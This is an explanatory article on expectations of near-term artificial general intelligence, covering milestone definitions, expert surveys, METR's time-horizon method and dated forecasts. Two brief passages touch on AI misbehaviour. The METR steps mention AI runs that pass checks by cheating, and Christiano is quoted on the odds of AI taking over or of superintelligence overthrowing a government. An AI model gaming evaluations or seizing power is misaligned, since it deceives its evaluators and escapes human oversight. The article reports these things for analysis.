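# Expectations of near-term artificial general intelligence: the evidence and the disagreement among experts

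## What is being predicted, and who expects it soon

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the usual name for AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people can. Informed forecasts of its arrival differ by decades. The AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit that forecasts AI progress, is near the early end. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) gives 2027 as the likely arrival year for automated AI researchers better than the best human ones, unless someone deliberately and substantially slows development. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives 2050 as the median expert's date for AGI, based on an April and May survey of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a standing group of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and people from industry.

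The two forecasts came half a year apart, during a period of fast-moving news, and the forecasters clearly disagree about how quickly the technology will advance. They also answered different questions, and a machine that does AI research better than any living person may still be bad at other work, such as tax law.

### Six milestones

*AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (Musser, September 2026) describes how the meaning of "AGI" has changed over the years. Researchers who had held on to the hope of thinking machines through the lean 1990s adopted the term long before company executives did. Generality and level of skill are separate. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. By the standard of generality, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford announced in 2023 that AGI was already here.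 When OpenAI released its Astra model on 3 September 2026, it suggested that AGI had arrived or was about to.

A date for "AGI" means little without the definition behind it. Besides LEAP's, two definitions come up often because a large 2023 survey of AI researchers used them: "high-level machine intelligence" and "full automation of labor". Two secondary accounts describe them, *Shrinking AGI timelines* by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) at the policy research organisation RAND. The AI Futures Project has its own milestones. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defined the Automated Coder, and the November update covers the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) and Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI).

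| Milestone | What the AI must do | Cost | Physical work | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI (LEAP) | Outperform a 90th-percentile professional of 2025 on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | At most five times the cost of equivalent human work | Left out | On sale, though not necessarily in wide use |
| High-level machine intelligence | Do every task better or more cheaply than people | Part of the comparison | Included | Not required |
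| Full automation of labor | Do every occupation | No figure in either account | Included | Required, according to RAND; 80,000 Hours does not mention it |
| Automated Coder | Matter more to a leading AI company's coding than all its human software engineers | No figure | Left out | In use inside the company |
| SAR | Be worth more to an AI company than a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI | No figure | Left out | Inside the company at most |
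| TED-AI | Outperform top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | No figure | Left out | Not required |

Forecasts can depend on how the question is worded. In the 2023 survey, the median date was 2047 for high-level machine intelligence and 2116 for full automation of labor. Sarma and colleagues attribute the gap to deployment, because they think the later milestone requires AI to be doing the work in the economy as well as being capable of it. 80,000 Hours reads the same question as being about ability, and finds the gap hard to explain, since an occupation is made up of tasks. If that reading is right, much of the 69-year gap reflects how respondents reacted to the wording. Sarma and colleagues also note that asking about a single definition in different ways can shift the answers by ten to fifteen years.

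The Automated Coder and the SAR are defined by what a company would choose if it had to, so either could arrive without anyone losing a job. They are also easier to reach than they may sound, because a company could prefer losing its engineers to losing its AI and still get far better software by using both. The human team in the definition of SAR works without AI, so people might still contribute to research after SAR exists. Outsiders would have trouble telling whether either had been reached, because only the company knows what it would choose.

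Of the AI Futures Project's milestones, TED-AI comes closest to the panel's AGI. It requires more skill (that of top experts, where LEAP requires the 90th percentile) but sets no limit on cost. Lifland and colleagues gave it a 35 to 65% chance of arriving before 2028, depending on the author. LEAP's median expert gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2039, assuming it arrives this century at all. Differences in definition therefore explain rather little of the gap. Sarma and colleagues found more generally that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions. For example, the *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* reports a disagreement between two researchers at Epoch AI, an institute that tracks trends in the field. Ege Erdil expects 30 to 35 years or more before AI drives substantial economic growth, and Matthew Barnett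 expects 10 to 15.

Economic growth is another milestone. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) lists others that people may be timing, including a given capability, its first effects in the physical world, and a "point of no return" after which human decisions no longer change the outcome. These could be years apart.

### Reading a timeline

In this field a "timeline" is a forecast of when some milestone will be reached. A careful timeline is a probability distribution, which assigns a probability to each year and to "never". People often summarize the distribution by its median or its mode. The median is the year by which the forecaster thinks the milestone is as likely as not to have been reached, and the mode is the single most likely year.

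The most likely year and the median year in a forecast can be well apart. Suppose a forecaster puts 20% on AGI arriving in 2027, 15% on 2028, 12% on 2029 and 8% on 2030, and spreads the other 45% thinly over later decades and "never". The most likely year is 2027. The chances add up to 47% by the end of 2029 and 55% by the end of 2030, so the median is 2030. AGI forecasts often have this shape because AGI cannot arrive before today but could arrive many decades from now.

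The best-known example is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published in April 2025. In it, a fictional company called OpenBrain goes from fully automating coding to building superintelligence (AI far better than the best people at virtually everything) within 2027. The group added a note that November clarifying that 2027 had been their most likely year for AGI at publication, and that their medians were somewhat later. If 2027 passes without AGI, the scenario will have been wrong about the date, but the forecast behind it allowed for that.

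Many forecasts are also conditional. The AI Futures Project's 2027 forecast assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, a condition that matters because the project itself is calling for one. LEAP's 2050 forecast assumes that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the median expert gave that an 80% chance. Multiplying LEAP's conditional probabilities by 80% gives a rough unconditional forecast of 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, which puts the even-odds year in the late 2050s. The calculation is approximate because it treats the medians of separate answers as one person's view, but it does show that the even-odds year is later than 2050 once the panel's doubts are included.

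Finally, forecasts can change within months. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 after three months. Few well-known people in AI publish forecasts precise enough to track this way. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, has charted the changing views of some researchers who do, using medians and intervals for the same milestone, when most purely cognitive work can be automated at better quality, speed and cost than people offer.

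### Who expects it soon

People have "short timelines" if they think AGI more likely than not by about 2030. Such people are unusually common around San Francisco Bay.

Many of the people who expect AGI soon work at AI companies. By early 2025 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all predicted AGI within five years. 80,000 Hours grants that such people see the next generation of systems before anyone else, but points out that they also have investors to impress and that people who doubt AI are unlikely to end up running AI companies. *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement signed by 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, says these companies believe they "could be close to automating AI research" and asks the US government to support work on tools for controlling the pace. The statement gives no date, and someone could sign it out of caution while expecting a long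 wait. Still, that many employees probably wouldn't have signed if they found its premise implausible.

A second group works at AI safety nonprofits, many of them in Berkeley. METR measures what AI systems can do on their own and assesses the risks. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute has worried about superhuman AI since the early 2000s, when hardly anyone else did.

Two overlapping communities surround these workplaces. The rationalists came together in the late 2000s around LessWrong, a website that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky founded for people who wanted to reason better, especially by learning about probability and common errors in thinking. Because of Yudkowsky's writing, the danger of superhuman AI was a central subject there from the start. Effective altruism took shape at about the same time, largely in Oxford, among people asking how a given amount of money or working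 time could do the most good. Many in the movement came to see preventing human extinction as a very high priority, and AI became one of its main concerns. 80,000 Hours belongs to this movement. Many people belong to both communities, and many others belong to neither but have friends and employers in common with them. *AI 2027* has five authors who illustrate this mixture: a former OpenAI researcher, a former researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a champion forecaster, a Harvard student, and Scott Alexander, probably the most widely read rationalist blogger.

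They also meet at the same events. Pariser (2026), in *What I saw around the Curve, 2026*, describes one in Berkeley in October 2026 that drew a few hundred researchers, executives, activists, funders and politicians. Pariser guessed that the people from companies and research groups had a median age of about 30, and described the mood as friendly on the surface, with an underlying dread "bordering on panic". Second Thoughts' *What I Saw Around The Curve* reports that attendees at the previous year's gathering broadly agreed that AI progress would keep accelerating, though there was also a lot of debate.

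Many of the region's researchers do not share the expectation. Joscha Bach of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness told Musser that a truly intelligent system would not need to take in the whole internet to learn. In October 2025, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued for much longer timelines. FutureSearch (2025), which had helped with the forecast behind *AI 2027*, reported that its own forecasters expected superhuman coding to take about three times as long as the other forecasters did. Dissent is easy to find in the Bay Area, but these examples do not establish what share of researchers there hold short timelines.

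The phrase "San Francisco consensus" hides that dissent. It comes from Eric Schmidt, who ran Google from 2001 to 2011, and The Harvard Crimson's *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt Warns AI Could Think For Itself* (2025) dates it to April 2025. It began as a joke. Futurism reported that, at a summit co-hosted by Schmidt's think tank, it meant things that only people in San Francisco believe, in this case that superintelligence would arrive within six years. Descriptions of what the consensus predicts have varied. In remarks quoted in *Eric Schmidt’s San Francisco Consensus about the impact of artificial intelligence* (2025), the prediction is that "the entire world will change" in two to six years. Schmidt's essay *The San Francisco Consensus* lists three shared beliefs: that larger models will keep bringing rapid progress, that superintelligence is two to five years off, and that the benefits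 will be unprecedented. Many people at the safety nonprofits hold the second belief and are frightened by it, so the third hardly describes them.

Schmidt's essay calls the consensus widespread in Silicon Valley but by no means universal, and adds that a consensus need not be true. In March 2026 Schmidt said that everyone in San Francisco believed it, then added "everyone I know, anyway", according to a transcript in The Singju Post (2026). By July other writers were using the phrase. Pethokoukis (2026), in *How fast is transformative AI approaching?*, contrasted it with an "Acela Corridor Consensus", named after the train between Washington and Boston. Its adherents are economists at banks, government bodies and think tanks who regard AI as an important technology but see no strong evidence of a break in history.

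### The argument for short timelines

Believers put the case in different ways, but most versions rest on four premises.

1. *Measured abilities are growing exponentially.* Growth is exponential when a quantity doubles, and doubles again, in roughly equal stretches of time. The favourite example is METR's time horizon, the length of software task, in skilled human working time, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. At 80% success the record stood at about an hour and a half in April 2026. By 8 May METR had measured an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos at 3 hours and 6 minutes. Two readings cannot establish a curve, and the premise concerns the whole series over several years.

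2. *The growth will continue for several more years.* Companies keep spending more on chips, electricity and data, and researchers keep finding better methods. Schmidt said in March 2026 that a limit must exist but that no slowdown was yet in sight. A few years would be enough, because doubling covers ground quickly. From 3 hours it takes just under six doublings to reach a working month and a little over nine to reach a working year. At one doubling every four months, the month-long task is two years away; at one a year, it is six.

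3. *AI will take over much of AI research and speed it up.* Schmidt's illustration was a company with a thousand excellent researchers that switches on an AI able to do their job. It can then run as many copies as it has electricity for, perhaps a million. Those copies design a better AI, which is better at research in its turn, and the result may be an "intelligence explosion" in which each gain brings the next one sooner. Schmidt said in the same conversation that this was not happening yet. Nor does the premise need a single dramatic moment, as Mowshowitz points out. People could drop out of the work by degrees.

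4. *Skill at AI research will carry over to most other intellectual work.* The first premise leans heavily on software tasks and the third is about a single profession, while AGI has to cover medicine, law, management and the rest. One way across is direct: planning, reading closely and checking one's own work are useful in any office. The other goes through the third premise. Once a company has an SAR, Mowshowitz argues, it can use it to build better AI, and a TED-AI soon follows. A person who accepts the first three premises and rejects this one could expect superhuman AI researchers in 2027 and AGI in 2050 without any contradiction.

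## What surveys of experts and forecasters show

A survey can show how many informed people accept the conclusion and how sure they are, but it cannot test any of these four premises. Surveying the same people again later can show whether new results have changed their minds. LEAP is the most useful survey for this purpose because the Forecasting Research Institute asks its panel for probabilities as well as dates and publishes the definitions behind them.

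### The expert panel

LEAP defines "expert" broadly. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts answered the second round of questions in August and September 2025: 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 research staff at policy think tanks. More than half were economists or policy researchers. Economists probably know more than computer scientists about how quickly firms adopt a new technology, but the AGI question is about what a system on sale can do, which computer scientists may be better placed to judge. The same round included 58 superforecasters, people with a proven record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments, and 1,022 members of the public.

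Some people decline to join the panel or later drop out. They may include researchers who expect to automate AI research by 2027 and are too busy for a monthly questionnaire, and people who dismiss the subject as hype and don't want to fill one out. Losing people at both extremes could make the panel look more united than the field is, even if the median barely changes.

The AGI question came in the eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. Panelists gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists, and then the year this would happen, assuming it does. The question used LEAP's full definition of AGI, with its 90th-percentile standard and its limit on cost. In a footnote, the Forecasting Research Institute instead describes the milestone as AI that beats "top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks", which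 is a stricter test of skill and has no limit on cost. Panelists probably answered the full version, since the institute sets it out in detail, but anyone who reads only the footnote will mistake the results for a forecast of something closer to TED-AI.

The median expert gave an 80% chance of agreement before 2100, with 2050 as the median year if it happens. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

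These dates are for when the panel would agree that AGI exists, which could be some time after the system itself appears. People have been arguing about whether AGI exists since at least 2023, and a large panel could take years to reach a majority. The panel may also never vote, since the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes a three-year project and anyone is unlikely to poll the same people in 2050. Their agreement is a stand-in for the judgement of informed people at the time.

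The 20% chance of no agreement this century is what moves the even-odds year from 2050 to the late 2050s:

| Year | Median expert's probability, if the panel agrees before 2100 | Multiplied by 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| About 2057 | 62.5% | 50% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

The third row is an estimate. An overall probability of 50% requires a conditional probability of 62.5%, because 80% of 62.5% is 50%. The conditional probability is 50% for 2050 and 75% for 2065, so linear interpolation puts it at 62.5% in 2057 or 2058. The same multiplication puts superforecasters' overall probability at 40% by 2047.

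Multiplying medians can give the wrong answer, as an example with three panelists shows. Ana gives AGI a 95% chance this century and, if it comes, a 50% chance of coming by 2050. Ben gives 80% and 30%. Carla gives 60% and 90%, because she thinks that either today's methods will work fairly soon or nothing will. The medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But the panelists' own overall chances for 2050 are 47.5%, 24% and 54%, so the real median is 47.5%. The multiplication would be exact if the panelists ranked in the same order on both questions, because the same person would then be in the middle on both. The error depends on how many panelists, like Carla, are less confident that AGI will come but expect it soon if it does.

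The median also does not show how much the experts differ. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes about half of the variation in expert forecasts across all of LEAP's early questions to each expert's own uncertainty and about half to disagreement between experts. The 26-year range from 2039 to 2065 reflects only the uncertainty of a hypothetical expert in the middle. If the AGI question resembles the others, and if "variation" means variance, then pooling everyone's forecasts would double the variance and widen the range by about 40%, to some 37 years. Many individual experts could therefore expect AGI much sooner while the median stayed at 2050. Still, Murphy and colleagues found that the vast majority of forecasts fell far short of what the heads of AI companies were warning about.

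LEAP's organisers misreported the answers to an early question, and the mistake bears on how to read these numbers. The question described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030 and asked panelists to predict what share of the panel would later choose each scenario. The first report presented their answers as the scenarios' probabilities, which can be very different. A panelist who is certain that 30% of colleagues will choose "rapid" answers 30%, even while believing that "rapid" has almost no chance of winning. After readers objected, the institute corrected the report and its forum post, and a blogger called titotal published a full explanation of the mistake. The AGI question avoids this problem because it asks for the probability that a majority will agree.

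Nobody can prove skill at forecasting AGI until it arrives or many predicted dates have passed, and records on shorter-term questions are only indirect evidence. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts, and its *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. That gives no reason to trust either 2047 or 2050 over the other. The two dates may both be too late, since the median LEAP expert has already underestimated progress on a hard programming test, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. But doing well on a programming test is much easier than outperforming professionals in every office job, and experts could misjudge the first without misjudging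 the second.

### What the panel has said since

The eighth wave was the first to repeat an earlier question, which was about AI's impact rather than the date of AGI. Panelists rated AI's effect by 2040 on Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale, which puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, nine months apart, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Fifteen percent of participants raised their forecast by more than a point, and 11% lowered theirs by that much. The whole expert group gave level 10 an average probability of 11%.

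Two more waves followed, from 19 May to 10 June and from 16 June to 7 July 2026. Neither published summary includes a new date for AGI, and both waves closed before Astra's release in September and METR's autumn report on the pace of progress at Anthropic. The 2050 figure therefore cannot show whether those events have changed the panel's views.

The later waves do, however, show what the panel thinks advanced AI would lead to. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both intellectual and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports forecasts of economic growth under each scenario. Advanced economies have grown by about 2% a year for two decades. In the rapid scenario, the median expert expected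 them to be growing by 5% a year in 2050, with a one in ten chance of 10% or more.

That is a surprisingly modest forecast for a world in which machines have been able to do nearly everything for twenty years. Perhaps the experts expect regulation, scarce resources or slow-moving institutions to limit growth. They may also have struggled to take an unlikely scenario seriously, and so kept their answers close to ordinary experience. Either way, the panel and people who expect an intelligence explosion disagree about more than dates.

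The scenario made more difference to forecasts of danger. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* asked about the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. With slow progress, the median expert put the chance at 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. With rapid progress, the figures were 5% and 10%.

In the same wave, the median expert gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030, and a 75% chance by 2034. This expectation may be one reason the panel's AGI date is late, because LEAP counts AGI only once it is on sale. A government that kept a system off the market would postpone the milestone even if the system already existed. The AI Futures Project's forecasts, by contrast, assume no substantial deliberate slowdown and count systems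 that never leave the company. It is unknown how many years the expected restrictions add to the panel's date.

### Surveys of AI researchers

Before LEAP, the standard reference was Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. Its median forecast was 2047 for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people, and 2116, 69 years later, for machines that can do every occupation.

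If both questions are about ability, as 80,000 Hours reads them, the gap suggests that many respondents had no settled forecast and formed one in response to the wording. Someone asked about tasks may think of things AI is getting better at every month, but when asked about occupations may think of a surgeon or a head teacher and find it hard to imagine AI replacing them. In that case, neither median would deserve much trust, and averaging them would not help.

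If the occupations question was about deployment, as Sarma and colleagues think, the answers can be consistent, because law, habit and a preference for dealing with people might keep humans in their jobs for some time. But 69 years is a long time for employers to keep paying people for work that machines already do better and more cheaply.

LEAP defines AGI in terms of both tasks and occupations, requiring AI to do most of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. Some of the effect that produced the 2116 date may therefore also be present in LEAP's 2050 date. The institute could test this by asking half the panel about a long list of tasks without mentioning occupations.

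For its 2025 report on the future of AI research, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a large scientific society, asked whether scaling up current approaches would yield AGI, and 76% of respondents doubted it. That is evidence against the simplest case for short timelines, in which companies need only build larger versions of what they have. It is weaker evidence about when AGI will arrive, because someone can think that an important idea is missing and expect researchers to find it soon. For example, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, November 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel says he has argued for a year and a half that current models lack basic learning abilities and are less productive as a result, but he still expects superintelligence by 2030.

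### Anthropic's staff and the public

LEAP surveys company employees alongside other experts. In August 2026, Anthropic asked its own employees and a large sample of US adults mostly the same questions. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91% of staff and 39% of US adults expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030.

*2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (Park, 2026), a Korean summary of the study, describes its method. The polling firm Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 adults from an opt-in online panel between 11 and 23 August and weighted their answers to match the population. Anthropic polled 1,334 employees from all departments between 9 and 12 August and did not weight their answers. Both groups judged when AI would be able to do each of eight tasks, from writing everyday emails to making a Nobel-level discovery, as well as a skilled professional,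 whether or not any company would use it for that. Every employee answered about 2030, while half of the public sample answered about 2027.

The analysis excluded adults who answered "don't know", which makes the public look slightly more confident than it was. Between 12 and 21% gave that answer, depending on the question. If the share for the Nobel question was within that range, the 39% becomes 31 to 34% of all adults who saw the question. Employees could skip a question but had no "don't know" option.

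The two groups largely agreed about what AI can do today, but differed over how fast it would improve and even more over how much of their own work it would be able to do. On average, employed adults expected AI to be able to do the work that takes up 28% of their working hours by 2030, while Anthropic's staff expected 75%. Over half of the staff thought AI would be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of US workers.

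A natural explanation is that Anthropic's staff have seen AI do more. Among adults who use AI at work, 26% said that a task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI, compared with 59% of Anthropic's staff. The researchers favour this explanation, partly because the two groups reason alike about the consequences. In both, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. But employees of an AI company also do work that suits AI unusually well. A programmer at Anthropic may be right about how AI affects programming there but wrong about how it affects nursing or selling houses. People who expect AI to change the world are also more likely to apply for a job at Anthropic, so some of the gap may have existed before they were hired.

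A Nobel-level discovery also falls far short of AGI. AI could make one in chemistry and still be unable to run a small business, so the 91% doesn't measure the share of staff with short timelines. The survey does show that very high expectations at one leading company extend well beyond the chief executive and the research teams.

Expectations outside the company are rising too. Morning Consult repeated the questions with 7,613 adults between 17 and 24 September, two weeks after Astra's release. The share expecting a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 had risen from 39% to 44%. With samples this large, the rise is unlikely to be due to chance, but the survey cannot show what caused it.

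Anthropic's researchers also used an economic model to calculate the growth in US output in 2030 that each person's answers implied. The median was 5.4% for adults and 17.1% for staff. The model derived these rates from answers about things like time saved and tasks handed over, while LEAP's experts forecast growth directly. The adults' median for 2030 is higher than the median LEAP expert's forecast for advanced economies in 2050, even after rapid progress, but probably few Americans expect growth that fast. Some of the difference may come from the model, which presumably turns time savings into output more readily than the experts would.

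### Dates from named people

Individuals can update their forecasts quickly, so their forecasts are often more recent than those in any survey. Several people in the field published new forecasts in November 2026, after METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as the historical rate.

The most dramatic forecast came from Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, once led work at OpenAI on making AI behave as intended, and recently joined OpenAI's board. Speaking as a private citizen in an interview (Patel, November 2026), Christiano gave a one in three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year if nothing slows development. Constantin (2026) reported that Christiano put the chance of AI taking over in 2027 at about 10%. If AI could take over only through such a superintelligence, the two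 figures would imply that Christiano sees roughly a 30% chance of takeover once it exists.

Eleven days later, Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026) brought together Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, one of the two Epoch researchers whose disagreement came up earlier. They agreed on a lot, though Patel had expected a debate. Kokotajlo put the chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 at above 50%, and Erdil put it at about 20%.

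| Person | Date of forecast | Milestone | Forecast | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano | 16 November 2026 | Superintelligence able to overthrow the government | One in three within a year, if nothing slows development | Patel |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 10 November 2026 | SAR | Likely in 2027, without a substantial deliberate slowdown | Lifland and colleagues |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 27 November 2026 | AI more competent than any human expert | Above 50% before 2029 | Patel |
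| Zvi Mowshowitz | 18 November 2026 | SAR | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 | Mowshowitz |
| Dwarkesh Patel | 24 November 2026 | Superintelligence | Expected by 2030 | Patel |
| Ege Erdil | 27 November 2026 | AI more competent than any human expert | About 20% before 2029 | Patel |
| Ege Erdil | 27 November 2026 | Full automation | Median 2040 | Patel |
| Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis | By April 2025 | AGI | Within five years | Kokotajlo and colleagues |

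The last row is much older than the others and shows only what the three chief executives thought then. The other rows cover several different milestones. An SAR needs to be good only at AI research, whereas Christiano's superintelligence would have to outmatch a government. Christiano also gave no median. Someone who sees a one in three chance this year might think the next few years almost as likely, or that if it does not happen soon it will take decades.

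Erdil is the most cautious forecaster in the table but still far less cautious than LEAP's median expert. Erdil gives a 20% chance that AI will beat every human expert by the end of 2028. The LEAP panel gives roughly a 20% chance that AI will beat a 90th-percentile professional by 2039, which is an easier standard with a later deadline. Erdil's earlier estimate of 30 years or more before AI drives substantial economic growth also looks out of date, since full automation by 2040 would presumably bring a great deal of growth.

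Some of these forecasts have changed quickly. In August 2026 Kokotajlo, the most bullish member of the AI Futures Project, gave SAR a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. By 10 November Lifland and colleagues all thought 2027 likely, and they named METR's report as the biggest single reason for the change. Mowshowitz thought the change went in the right direction but should have come months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already been describing a similar pace of work. He also worried that some people were now overreacting and treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome. Lifland and colleagues wrote that, without a deliberate slowdown, it would be surprising but not shocking to see nothing close to an SAR by the end of 2028.

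These forecasts are not independent evidence. The people in the table read one another's work and appear on the same podcast, and Mowshowitz describes both the AI Futures Project's new dates and Christiano's as reactions to METR's report. If METR has overestimated the pace at Anthropic, several of the forecasts are probably too early for the same reason. People who expect nothing dramatic also have less reason to publish a date, so a table of dated forecasts will tend to over-represent those who think AGI is close.

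## Extending the measured trend in AI abilities

Many of these forecasters start from the same chart, METR's plot of how long a task each new AI system can complete. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* reports that the AI Futures Project called the data behind it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". The chart supports the first two premises of the argument for short timelines, that task length has grown exponentially and that it will continue to. If both are true, we can calculate when AI could complete a task that takes a skilled person a year. It is harder to say whether such an AI could also do a year of somebody's job.

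### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the method. METR had noticed that AI agents often knew how to do each step of a task but had trouble stringing many steps together, so the time a task takes a person should be a good guide to how hard it is for AI. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

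1. *Collect tasks.* The set in use since January 2026 has 228, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each has written instructions and clear criteria that a program can check.
2. *Time people on them.* Professionals with about five years' experience work as quickly as they can. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives a very slow attempt less weight than an ordinary average would. Attempts of one hour and four hours make a two-hour task.
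3. *Run the AI on the same tasks.* Each system gets six separate runs per task, with tools. Reviewers then look for runs in which it passed the check by cheating.
4. *Fit a curve.* A logistic curve, shaped like a stretched S, gives the system's chance of success at each task length.
5. *Read off the horizon.* The 50% horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is where it crosses 80%.

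If *p* is the chance of success and *t* is the human time, the curve is

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* − *b* × log₂(*t*)

where *a* reflects how capable the system is and *b* how quickly its success falls off as tasks get longer. Claude Mythos Preview, with its 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes, had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours. If the longer horizon was exactly 16 hours, the two are 2.4 doublings apart and *b* is about 0.58. Each doubling of task length then cuts the odds of success by a little under half, so the model would complete about 64% of eight-hour tasks and 36% of 32-hour tasks.

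A horizon measures the difficulty of tasks rather than the time an AI agent spends on them, and agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. It also averages over very uneven results. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, but METR found that on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

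The human times are less reliable than the chart suggests. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, report that METR typically had about four attempts per task, but had no valid measurement for 29% of tasks and used an expert's figure instead. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, tested how much such weaknesses matter. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, because an error that affects all the systems equally doesn't change the slope. The doubling time could still be biased if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, which would make the long tasks look shorter than they are.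 ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data to check this.

### How fast the horizon has grown

In the original data, which ran from 2019 to early 2025, the 50% horizon doubled about every seven months. In January 2026 METR released a revised version with 73 new tasks, 15 fewer old ones and changes to 53 others. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) compares the two:

| Systems released | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, version 1.1 | Growth per year at the version 1.1 rate |
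|---|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| From 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 7 times |
| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

The first row is a weak test of the revision because METR kept the earliest systems' old scores instead of rerunning them. The trend is faster in the other rows, partly because the new tasks lowered the estimates for older systems (by 35% and 57% for two versions of GPT-4) and raised GPT-5's by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones. "Four months" is therefore approximate, and METR's 95% interval for systems from 2023 onward runs from 107 to 161 days.

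By then, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), the best systems had nearly saturated the revised task set. It had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of them. This made estimates of long horizons imprecise. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives the example of Claude Opus 4.6, whose 50% horizon METR put at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. For Mythos Preview the interval was 8.5 to 55 hours, and according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more. METR now warns that any measurement above 16 hours is unreliable. Mythos Preview's 80% horizon is a safer starting point for a forecast, because it falls in a range where METR has more tasks and better human times.

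METR's update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones to the set. Its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about one working week, and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months. That is close to what the earlier readings implied. A horizon of 16 hours in March, doubling every 3.6 months, would have been about 51 hours when Astra came out in September.

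The longest tasks still depend on estimates of how long people would take, which are hard to replace with measurements. Timing four people on a year-long task would take four person-years of skilled work, and the systems it was meant to test might be out of date by the time the result arrived.

Tasks that call for judgement pose a different problem, because no program can score them. In one METR task, AI systems designed new tests of AI, and METR's researchers graded the designs. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the staff considered none of them useful. In another task, the systems graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Models have improved at designing tests, from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier to "borderline above the bar" for newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5. But a handful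 of human grades is too little data to estimate a doubling time, and Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such work to remain difficult to establish.

### From three hours to a working year

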